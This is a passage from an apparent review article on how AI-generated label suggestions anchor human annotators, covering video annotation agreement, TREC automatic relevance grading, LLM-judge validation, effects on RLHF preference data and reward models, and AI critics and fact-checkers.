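Here $I(U,V)$ is how much knowing one rater's grouping reveals about the other's, $E[I]$ is the amount expected by chance, and $H$ is the entropy of a grouping, which is higher when there are more groups of similar size. Like kappa, AMI is 1 when the groupings match perfectly and about 0 when they match only as well as expected by chance.

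AMI is sensitive to where raters place boundaries. If two raters each divide a 40-second clip into two events, one at 20 seconds and the other at 25, their AMI, calculated second by second, is only about 0.55. But it doesn't depend on the names they give the events. If both raters place the boundary at 20 seconds, and one calls the first event normal and the second abnormal while the other does the reverse, their AMI is 1.

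The agreement scores given earlier, 0.62 without suggestions and 0.67 with them, are average AMIs between raters. Alignment with the human consensus was 0.64 for assisted raters and 0.63 for blind raters. The paper uses this comparison to examine whether suggestions changed what raters took events to mean, but the measure ignores label names, so it cannot answer that question.

### A consensus that included assisted labels

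Each clip's consensus pooled six annotations, three of them assisted, and the researchers compared each annotation with the consensus that included it. If suggestions had moved the assisted raters' labels far from the blind raters' labels, the consensus would have fallen between the two groups, and both could still have scored about 0.64.

In *AI-Boosted Video Annotation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Gutiérrez, Mora and colleagues (2025) report the same AMI scores but describe the procedure differently. They appear to have built one consensus from the assisted annotations and another from the blind ones, so each group would have been compared only with itself. Their consensus also keeps frames together only where every rater did, so an unusual annotation changes the reference it is scored against.

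Schulz and colleagues' cross-group test would have been more informative. Each clip has nine pairs of one assisted and one blind rater, and three pairs of blind raters. The researchers don't compare agreement in the two kinds of pair, but they plan to release the individual annotations, which would make the comparison possible.

### Boundaries moved more than categories

The same study looks at boundaries and categories separately. The table's first three rows describe variation between raters, and the two entropy rows describe how varied a clip's labels were overall.

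| | Blind | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of start times (seconds) | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times (seconds) | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in number of events | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Entropy of event classes | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of normal/abnormal marks | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Assisted raters agreed more closely on when an event started and ended, but varied more in how many events they marked. The entropies barely changed, which the researchers take to mean that suggestions mainly standardised boundaries and did not change the categories.

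The fall in boundary spread is good evidence for the first half of that interpretation. The entropies are weak evidence for the second half because they could stay constant even if disagreement disappeared. The study calculates each clip's entropy from all its time segments, pooled across raters. If every rater calls the first half of a clip normal and the second half abnormal, the entropy is the same as if half the raters call the whole clip normal and the other half call it all abnormal.

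The record of raters' edits is more convincing. Raters left only 24% of suggested segments unchanged, moved a boundary on 65%, relabelled 50% and reversed the normal/abnormal mark on 32%. They were clearly doing more than approving the model's output. But we don't know how often blind raters would have disagreed with the model's marks. If they disagreed half the time, reversing 32% implies an adoption rate of 0.36. Raters also never deleted a suggested segment, and the researchers acknowledge that people can edit actively while keeping to a structure the model proposed.

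The assisted annotations did move towards the model in one respect. The researchers used CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to measure how well each annotation grouped similar frames. The suggestions came from the same family of models. With suggestions, the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.41, and scores were higher in 25 of the 30 clips. The 2025 paper describes the increase as an improvement in quality. The 2026 paper more cautiously describes it as standardisation, since a higher score could mean only that raters had adopted the model's way of dividing the video.

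### Why the shifts were smaller

Expertise doesn't explain why the raters in both studies differed from the crowd workers who labelled community conversations. The video raters were novices, and the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study moved their labels a long way towards GPT-4's. Practice on the task may matter more than knowledge of the field. The raters in medicine had each labelled 250 texts before they saw a suggestion, so they had had time to form their own habits.

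Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, say that earlier research, including Schulz and colleagues' study, found no measurable bias among experts. This claim is too strong, because Schulz and colleagues did measure a bias, though they judged it negligible.

Beck and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the quality of suggestions matters. They asked 21 untrained students to label tweets by their attitude to government measures against Covid-19. Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled, and seven saw suggestions from a model that was updated as they worked. On 60 control tweets, kappa was 0.48 and accuracy was 71% for the students who saw no suggestions, compared with 0.78 and 91% for those who saw the first model's suggestions.

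The gain is real, but the test was very favourable. The control tweets were among the 200 that the experts had labelled, and the model's suggestions were right on 97% of them, compared with only 68% of tweets held out of training. Students accepted about 73% of suggestions overall. If they accepted about 91% on the control tweets, which made up 30% of their work, they accepted only about 65% on the rest. So they seem to have been more selective when the suggestions were worse, although the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were incorrect.

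The reasoning-step model was mediocre too, with F1 scores of 0.63 in medicine and 0.55 in teaching, and the experts accepted only a little over half of its suggestions. Poor suggestions can still change many labels, though. GPT-4's did, even though it scored only 0.47 against the crowd workers who labeled blind. Raters may reject only obvious errors, and a quote that only loosely fits a theme is rarely one. The reasoning-step model had also learned from the same experts' consensus, so a rater who adopted its suggestions would often have moved closer to colleagues who worked blind.

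The kind of decision raters make may also matter. Moving a boundary by a second rarely changes what a video annotation means, so raters can accept the model's timing without giving up an opinion. Many of the suggestions that the experts in Schulz and colleagues' study rejected were wrong only about where a step began or ended.

Both studies are also small. A study can show that an effect is absent only if its margin of error rules out any effect large enough to matter. The video study reports a margin for the time saved (12% to 33%) but not for alignment with the consensus. If the difference in alignment typically varied by 0.15 from clip to clip, 30 clips would give a margin of about 0.05 either way, as large as the rise in agreement between raters. Schulz and colleagues had 851 texts but only one pair of blind raters in each field. More texts would measure that pair's agreement more precisely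 but wouldn't show how well another pair would agree.

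## Automatic judges checked by people who have seen their verdicts

In the studies discussed so far, people produced the labels with a model's help. In many projects now, a model called an automatic judge labels or scores every output, and people check a sample. The researchers then report how often the people agreed with the judge as evidence that its labels are sound.

When raters choose a label without seeing the judge's, a match is evidence that the judge can stand in for another person. If they see the judge's label first, they are closer to deciding whether that label is acceptable than which label fits the output, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

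Suppose a judge labels 100 chatbot responses as biased or unbiased, and 20 of them are borderline, meaning half of all people would call them biased. If the judge labels the other 80 as everyone would, a blind rater agrees with it on about 90 of the 100. A rater who only has to say whether each label is acceptable may approve all 100. The same rater might also approve every label from a second judge that disagreed with the first on all 20 borderline responses and no others.

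An acceptability check is still useful for finding labels that nobody would defend. But it is easier to pass than a test of blind agreement, and anchoring makes it easier still.

### Four ways to grade search results

One of the few direct comparisons of blind and assisted checking comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research teams enter search systems, NIST's assessors grade the passages the systems find, and the grades determine how the systems rank. In 2024, one track tested systems that find passages for a chatbot to base its answers on. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each consisting of one system's results for all 301 queries.

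*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four grading procedures on this track. Three used UMBRELA, an open-source program that has GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer). All four started from the passages that the runs had ranked in their top 20.

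| Procedure | Passages that people graded | Model's grade visible | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | All | No | 27 |
| Filtered | Those the model graded 1 or higher | No | 29 |
| Post-edited | Those the model graded 1 or higher | Yes | 30 |
| Automatic | None | – | 301 |

Filtering spared the assessors about 40% of the passages. In the post-edited procedure, they saw the remaining passages grouped by the model's grade and could change any grade.

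The researchers ranked the runs by each set of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. With 77 runs there are 2,926 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order about 160 pairs differently. The table compares the automatic ranking with each of the others on the same queries. nDCG is higher when a run puts the most relevant passages near the top of its first 20 or 100 results, and recall is the share of all relevant passages that appear in its first 100.

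| Correlation with the automatic ranking | Fully manual | Filtered | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20, averaged over queries | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.867 |
| nDCG@100, averaged over queries | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| Recall@100, averaged over queries | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| nDCG@20, query by query | 0.553 | 0.616 | 0.718 |
| nDCG@100, query by query | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.829 |
| Recall@100, query by query | 0.829 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

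The first column provides a blind check, which many validations of automatic judges lack. The assessors in the fully manual procedure did not see the model's grades, so anchoring cannot explain the correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

Upadhyay and colleagues also compared the two assisted rankings with the fully manual one and saw no obvious sign that the assisted rankings came closer to it than the automatic ranking did. They conclude that automatic grades can replace manual ones to rank systems in contests like this, and that adding people brings no obvious benefit to justify the cost.

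### Why assistance added so little

Assistance could do little to improve the overall rankings because the automatic grades already reproduced them well. The model was more lenient than the assessors, grading about 32% of passages on the 27 manual queries as non-relevant, compared with their 52%. But leniency that raises every run's score by a similar amount doesn't change the order of the runs. Many other differences cancel out over 27 queries, though not within a single query, where the correlation for nDCG@20 was only 0.553.

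The assessors also could not correct the model when it graded a relevant passage 0, because neither assisted procedure showed them the passages with that grade. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", for example, the model gave a 0 to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while an assessor in the manual procedure gave it the top grade. The researchers agreed with the model's grade, but under either assisted procedure it would have stood even if it had been wrong.

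Anchoring probably contributed too. The filtered and post-edited procedures differed only in whether assessors saw the model's grades, and the query-by-query correlation for nDCG@20 was 0.10 higher when they did. Assessors graded 28% of the filtered passages as non-relevant when they couldn't see the model's grades and 24% when they could. Of the passages that the model had graded 3, assessors lowered roughly 43% to a 2 in the manual procedure and 30% in the post-edited one.

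In the worked model, these two comparisons imply adoption rates of about 0.15 and 0.3. The estimates are rough because each procedure used different queries, which the assessors chose based on their interests. When the researchers recalculated the query-by-query correlations on random samples of two thirds of the queries, most nDCG@20 results fell within 0.09 of the average.

The test was also unfair to assistance because it used different queries. The automatic and manual rankings came from the same 27 queries, while the assisted rankings came from others. A system that is good at history questions, for example, can change rank between two sets of queries even if the grading is perfect. The assisted rankings seem to have done about as well as the automatic one despite this handicap, so the assessors may have improved the grades in a way this design could not detect.

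Upadhyay and colleagues also point out that no two people graded the same queries independently. Assessors are known to disagree about relevance, so without that comparison we can't say whether 0.553 is worse than a second assessor would have achieved.

### The dispute over circularity

Researchers disagreed about automatic grading even before these results. Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of the paper, had argued against automatic grading without people. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, describe the objections critics raised afterwards.

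Clarke and Dietz argue that Kendall's tau gives little information about the top of the ranking, where progress happens, and that automatic grades did not reliably identify the best systems. They also report that a run built to exploit the public grading method came 5th under automatic grading and 28th under manual grading. If the other runs kept their order, that fall would reverse only 23 of the 2,926 pairs of runs and lower tau by less than 0.02. Reversing the order of the whole top ten would lower it by only 0.03. Automatic grading can therefore pick the wrong best system even when its correlation with manual grading is 0.89.

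The critics' deeper objection is that the evaluation is circular. Ranking passages and grading them are nearly the same task, since both require estimating how relevant a passage is to a query. If a system uses a language model to rank passages and a similar model grades the results, the two can make the same mistakes, which then count in the system's favor. Training a search system on a model's grades makes this worse because the system learns to find passages the model grades highly, whether or not they are relevant.

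Balog and colleagues tested part of this on data from TREC's 2019 and 2020 contests. They found that automatic judges significantly favoured systems that used language models to rank passages. The judges were also poor at detecting small but statistically significant differences between systems. A preliminary experiment found no evidence that the judges were biased by whether a person or an AI had written the passage.

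The researchers and their critics are partly answering different questions. Automatic grades seem good enough to sort 77 very different runs into a rough order, and current models would probably do this better than GPT-4o. The grades are much less convincing for choosing among close rivals or for judging systems built on similar models. One run ranked 5th under the judge's grades but 28th under blind grading. Post-editing would not necessarily correct such an error, because assessors would see the judge's favourable grades alongside the passages.

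### Going back over the disagreements

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) asked raters first which label fitted and then whether the judge's label was acceptable. The study examined whether chatbots express social bias over the course of a conversation, and GPT-4o mini judged each response as biased or unbiased. To check the judge, three of the paper's authors labelled 125 responses from 25 conversations without seeing its labels or each other's. Each then went back to the responses they had labelled differently from the judge, read its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable.

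| | Blind | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters agrees with the judge | 79% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa between majority and judge | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| All three raters agree | 74% | 83% |
| Fleiss's kappa among raters | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The majority disagreed with the judge on about 26 responses at first and on about 4 after the review. The review could only raise agreement with the judge, because raters revisited only responses on which they had disagreed with it. Any mistake a rater shared with the judge stayed in the data.

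Agreement among the raters also rose because, although they made their second decisions independently too, they had moved towards the same set of labels. If "biased" was the rarer label, as seems likely, the published statistics imply that raters used it for about 16% of responses when blind and about 23% after the review. The judge apparently labelled more responses "biased" than the blind raters did, and its reasons persuaded them to change their labels.

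That may have made the labels better. The study's definition of bias covers responses that subtly normalise a stereotype, which a rater can easily miss until someone points it out. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong label seem reasonable, and the review had no test for this. One way to test it would have been to include labels that were probably wrong and count how often raters accepted them, as Riley and colleagues did with error marks in translations.

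Hida and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the second set of figures as independent agreement, and they base their validation of the judge on the first. However, their headline figure for blind agreement is a Gwet's AC1 of 0.70, not the kappa of 0.31. They prefer AC1, another chance-corrected measure, because kappa can be unreliable when one label is much rarer than the other.

### Keeping the judge's labels on screen

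*Divide, Cache, Conquer*, the emotion-labelling study described earlier, instead kept the model's labels on screen to save time, since agreement had fallen only slightly without them. The paper does not report the level of agreement in the blind round or how many texts that round covered.

A slight fall in agreement when raters are blind is compatible with some anchoring. Suppose raters matched the model on 75% of labels when they saw its answers, and the adoption rate was 0.2. They would have matched it on about 69% when blind, which many people would call a slight decrease.

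The study's final check used positive specific agreement, which ignores cases where both sides answered no. The two raters scored 0.79 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.80 with the model. These figures apparently come from labels the raters gave with the model's answers on screen. Positive specific agreement is mathematically identical to F1, the score that suggestions inflated so much for GPT-4 in the community conversations. The inflation may have been small here. Blind labels for the last 160 texts would have shown whether it was, and would have taken 50% more time.

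In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) hid one of the model's labels but left strong clues to it. Three raters chose the main propaganda technique, such as flag-waving or whataboutism, in each of 355 tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine. Without suggestions, all three chose the same technique for 7.6% of tweets, and alpha was 0.12.

In a second study, the language model Llama 3.3 marked the propagandistic passages in each tweet and named each one's technique. Raters saw these annotations but not the model's label for the whole tweet, which the researchers hid to keep the raters' decisions more independent. All three raters now agreed on 47.9% of tweets, alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds.

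The raters could often have guessed the hidden label from the visible ones. Across the dataset, in tweets with at least three marked passages, the first passage's label matched the hidden one 77% of the time. A rater who copied that label would have agreed well with the model and with anyone else who did the same.

Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement. The second study also replaced the most experienced rater with a newcomer, while the two remaining raters had more practice. Its tweets were chosen to cover the techniques more evenly, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and can raise alpha. But the share of tweets on which all three raters agreed rose sixfold, and that share is not corrected for chance.

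The researchers then compared the raters' majority label with the model's hidden label and found a kappa of 0.84. About 10% of the tweets, the ones that divided raters most, had no majority label, so Sahitaj and colleagues used "a random LLM prediction" as the human label. If this was the model's own label for the same tweet, every such tweet counted as agreement, and counting them as disagreements would lower kappa to about 0.74. If they drew the prediction some other way, it could have raised kappa by less or even lowered it.

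### Agreeing more with a model than with other people

Raters can agree closely with a model without being anchored by it. *Essential-Web V1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents that a small model sorted by subject, type and quality. The researchers judged the quality of such labels by comparing them with labels from larger language models instead of people, and ran a test to justify this choice. Six people labelled 1,150 documents in four categories, with three people per document.

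| | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38–0.54 |
| A person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48–0.72 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56–0.74 |
| The two models | 0.81 |

Each of the six people agreed more with either model than with any other person. The account of the test doesn't say whether they saw a model's labels.

If they did work blind, the models may have been more accurate than the people. For yes/no labels on balanced items, two labellers with independent errors and accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$ have a kappa of $(2A_1-1)(2A_2-1)$. Two people who are each right 85% of the time reach 0.49 with each other, but each reaches 0.63 with a model that is right 95% of the time. Two labellers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the model is wrong less often than a person. "Right" here could also mean close to the most common human reading, which may itself be wrong.

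Anchoring on a mediocre model can produce almost the same figures. In the worked example where the raters and the model are each right 75% of the time and the adoption rate is 0.5, kappa is 0.44 between two raters and 0.63 between a rater and the model. Someone who saw only the kappas could not tell whether the model was better than the raters or had merely influenced them.

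## Preference labels and the reward models trained on them

Developers who train a model on assisted labels also train it on whatever the raters adopted from the suggestions. This risk is greatest with preference data, because many comparisons have no correct answer that developers could use to detect the influence.

Most projects collect preference data by showing a rater two responses to the same prompt, but some have raters score each response instead. In HelpSteer2, one of the two public datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, three to five raters gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The difference between a rater's scores for two responses shows which one that rater preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls designing the rating interface more of an art than a science, since researchers know little about how small changes to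 it affect people's choices.

This interface can show the rater a model's suggested winner or draft scores. If the draft scores are 4 and 3, a rater who leaves both unchanged has recorded a preference without comparing the responses. The interface may also show a written critique, which doesn't identify a winner but can make one response look worse. Raters may also consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

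### Raters who consult a chatbot unasked

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies that hire contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's responses forbid them to use AI, and have fired some who did. One contractor said that people lose the work over it "all the time". But the report relies on a few anonymous contractors and internal documents, and gives no rate.

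Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to write summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one roughly halved that figure.

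More recent estimates vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged participants who pasted in outside text in suspicious ways or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI, they detected no AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written answers.

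These rates may not carry over to preference data, where raters mostly click. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the people they flagged had also used AI on the multiple-choice questions. Only 67% of the flagged people passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of everyone else. The chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all passed it, so some of the flagged people were probably clicking carelessly without any help.

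Detecting AI use would also be harder, because a rater who asks a chatbot which response is better doesn't need to paste any text. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were no faster than the others. Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). That test, led by a Prolific researcher, covered fully automated answers, not people who consult a chatbot and then click for themselves.

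The worked model can estimate how much undisclosed chatbot use would affect agreement. Suppose a share $u$ of raters copy the same chatbot's verdicts, which resemble those of another human rater. The average adoption rate is then $u$, and the copying closes $u^2$ of the gap between blind and perfect agreement. That is less than a hundredth of the gap at 8%, but about 70% at 84%. Occasional copying therefore barely affects agreement, but on the platforms where it is most common, most of the apparent consensus could come from the chatbot.

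### A contested pair in the Bradley–Terry model

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the gap between their scores, $r_A - r_B$. If a share $q$ of raters choose A, the gap that fits their choices best is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If raters split evenly when they work blind, the reward gap should be 0. If an interface then suggests A and the adoption rate is 0.5, half the choices follow the suggestion and the other half still split evenly, so 75% of choices are for A. The fitted reward gap becomes ln 3, about 1.10.

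Many projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label, or only the pairs on which all raters agree. Both practices widen the fitted gap further. With three raters, all three choose A 42% of the time and all three choose B 1.6% of the time. Among unanimous cases, A therefore wins 27 times as often as B, so the fitted gap is ln 27, or 3.30.

| A pair that divides blind raters evenly | Blind | A suggested, adoption rate 0.5 |
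|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose A | 50% | 75% |
| Fitted gap, every label used | 0 | 1.10 |
| Fitted gap, majority of three | 0 | 1.69 |
| Three raters are unanimous | 25% | 44% |
| Fitted gap, unanimous cases only | 0 | 3.30 |
| Best possible accuracy in predicting a rater's choice | 50% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 50% | 62.5% |

No one has measured the adoption rate for preference comparisons, so 0.5 is only an assumption. The estimates in earlier sections, which are for other tasks, range from about 0.15 to 0.6 or more. At a rate of 0.2, the gap would be 0.41 if every label were used, and three raters would be unanimous 28% of the time.

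A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs is meant to remove contested ones, but suggested labels make contested pairs more likely to pass. Suppose blind raters split evenly on half of the pairs in a dataset, and 95% of them prefer the same response on each of the other pairs. When three blind raters label each pair, 23% of the pairs that pass the filter are contested. If the raters see suggestions, with an adoption rate of 0.5, and the suggestions match the popular choice on every clear pair, the contested share rises to 32%.

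The public version of HelpSteer2 uses such a filter, leaving out pairs with high disagreement, and Dsouza and Kovatchev raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64 by dropping the comparisons on which their two raters differed most. They also found that when the same people rated the same responses in two task formats, a pair that divided them in one format often didn't in the other. The correlation between the disagreements in the two formats was only 0.2. Agreement on a pair therefore partly depends on how the developer asks the question, even when raters see no suggested labels.

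### How the suggesting model's taste becomes a reward

A reward model learns features that predict which response wins across thousands of pairs, rather than fitting each pair separately. If the suggestions on contested pairs were random, agreement between raters would still rise, but no feature would predict the suggestions, and the reward model would still score the two responses about equally (unless it memorised individual pairs). But if the suggesting model usually favours long answers, length predicts the raters' choices, and the reward model learns to reward length as though people wanted it.

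Zhang and colleagues tested an automatic judge on pairs in which one response complied with a request, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better. The judge chose the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. Suppose a judge like this, leaving out ties, suggested winners to raters who would otherwise split evenly. At an adoption rate of 0.5, about 65% of raters would choose the complying response. A reward model trained on their choices would then score compliance 0.60 higher than refusal, even though people had no shared preference on these requests.

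The size of the gap matters because developers train another model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, this training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With a gap of ln 3 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the finished model can still produce A almost every time even if raters only modestly preferred it.

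Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it correctly predicts choices held out of training. If raters also saw suggestions when they made those choices, learning the bias raises the reward model's score. In the half-contested dataset above, a reward model that has learned the suggesting model's preferences predicts 86% of the choices made with suggestions but only 72.5% of those made without them.

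Developers often compare this accuracy with the rate at which raters agree with each other, which they treat as a human ceiling. In the example, the ceiling rises from 70% with blind raters to 79% with assisted ones. The reward model would appear to predict people better than other people do, by 7 points instead of about 2. Real ceilings are far enough below 100% for this to happen. In a widely used Anthropic dataset, researchers and raters agreed on 63% of pairs.

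### How reward models treat disagreement

Standard reward models handle contested pairs badly even when raters label them without seeing a model's suggestions. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, then tested whether a small reward gap identified pairs on which people strongly disagreed. On this test, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a small gap did not indicate disagreement.

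Reward models improved when they predicted a range of rewards for each response, with a wider range where people are likely to differ, but not when they used every rater's label instead of the majority label. The best range-predicting model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models use disagreements in the labels to learn where people differ. Shared suggestions would remove some of those disagreements, so a developer who collected assisted labels would have less of the information these models need.

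Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a view, or form one on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A suggested winner would be a strong cue for raters with no settled view. Filtering for consistency could then fail to remove these raters, because those who follow the same suggestion twice look consistent, as the translation raters did with GEMBA's marks.

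In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty raters on Prolific chose between two chatbot responses on each trial and then justified their choice. On four trials per rater, the page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Raters failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One rater chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then after the swap praised the other response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

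Raters in the experiment saw a false record of their own choice, not a model's suggestion. They could not see the other response, and they may have trusted the record or not bothered to object. Still, people who readily justify the opposite of what they chose probably held many of their original preferences weakly, and weak preferences should be the easiest for a suggestion to change.

### What happens when the labels change

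Wu also measured how altered labels affect a reward model by training two small models on Anthropic's preference data with some of the labels randomly reversed. With 10% reversed, one model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. But the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as more labels were reversed, halving at 16% for one model and 33% for the other.

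When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. This is worrying because suggestions probably change labels most often on such close pairs.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random picks when scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

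Reversing labels at random, however, shrinks the gap on clear pairs and leaves an even split even, whereas a shared suggestion creates a gap on a pair that raters would otherwise split evenly. Shrinking reward gaps, the warning sign in Wu's experiment, might therefore never appear with assisted labels, and the gaps could even grow.

What raters see can also change the reward a model learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question shifted people's stated preferences, and with them the reward function that an algorithm inferred. The researchers chose the wording to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions better, and the effect varied between tasks.

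Researchers have found that suggestions change labels in other tasks, and that altered preference labels change reward models and the responses they select. But no published study appears to have trained one reward model on blind preferences and another on assisted preferences for the same pairs. We can therefore only infer from these separate results that suggestions would pass a model's preferences on to a reward model, though the inference is fairly safe if raters adopt suggestions at anything like the rates seen in other tasks.

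### Comparisons made with a critique

The best-known experiments on giving raters critiques come from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so each program had at least one known flaw.

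CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. In another test, on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. The aided contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

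McAleese and colleagues next ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

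This isn't a controlled comparison, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, the problems it found would affect 6% of the total, the same share as without critiques. The contractors may also have accepted some problems because the critique described them persuasively. But many of the problems were probably real ones that the first raters had missed.

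In the test closest to an ordinary preference comparison, critiques did not significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which failed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, an early version, to find. Stronger critics might do better, but the result shows that an impressive critique doesn't always lead to a better preference label.

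McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce "new consistent biases in labels" that harm training. They say an ideal study would compare models trained on data collected with and without critiques, but that this would be too expensive.

A later example suggests how a shared critique might affect agreement. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The comparison covers only one paper and the two groups were different people, so it illustrates the effect but can't establish it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports much larger experiments with several kinds of AI help, but on fact-checking rather than preferences.

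### When raters miss a real flaw

Critiques are most useful when a response has a flaw that people overlook. Suppose response B contains a serious bug but looks more polished than response A. Only 30% of blind raters notice the bug, and they all choose A. Of the rest, 80% choose B. Overall, 44% choose A, so the fitted gap is −0.24 and the reward model scores the broken code higher. Collecting more blind labels would only make this error more certain.

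If a critique raises the share who notice the bug to 70%, 76% choose A. The gap becomes 1.15 in favour of the working program, and the chance that two raters agree rises from 51% to 64%. These figures are almost the same as for the toss-up pair with a suggested winner (1.10 and 62.5%), so the two sets of labels look alike in the data even though the critique corrected an error and the suggested winner created a preference.

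Unlike a suggested winner, a critique gives raters something to check. A rater can look for the bug it describes, and a developer can test the program afterwards. Such errors contributed to only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled (14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2), though flaws that every rater missed would not show up as disagreements. Critiques help much less with pairs that divide people over length, tone or whether to refuse, where a change in the labels cannot be checked against a known error.

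## Fact-checkers shown different parts of an AI's answer

Critiques help raters most when raters can check the claims in them. Fact-checking is a good test of this because raters can look claims up and researchers can tell whether an AI's help corrected or misled a rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided an AI fact-checker's answers into parts and measured which parts made raters more accurate.

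The study used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, the chatbot explains why some lakes are green, and the rater checks the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three raters trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as the reference label.

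The researchers built the AI fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro to work in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers who researched the sentences online without the AI's help were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about five workers per sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

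### Dividing the work by confidence

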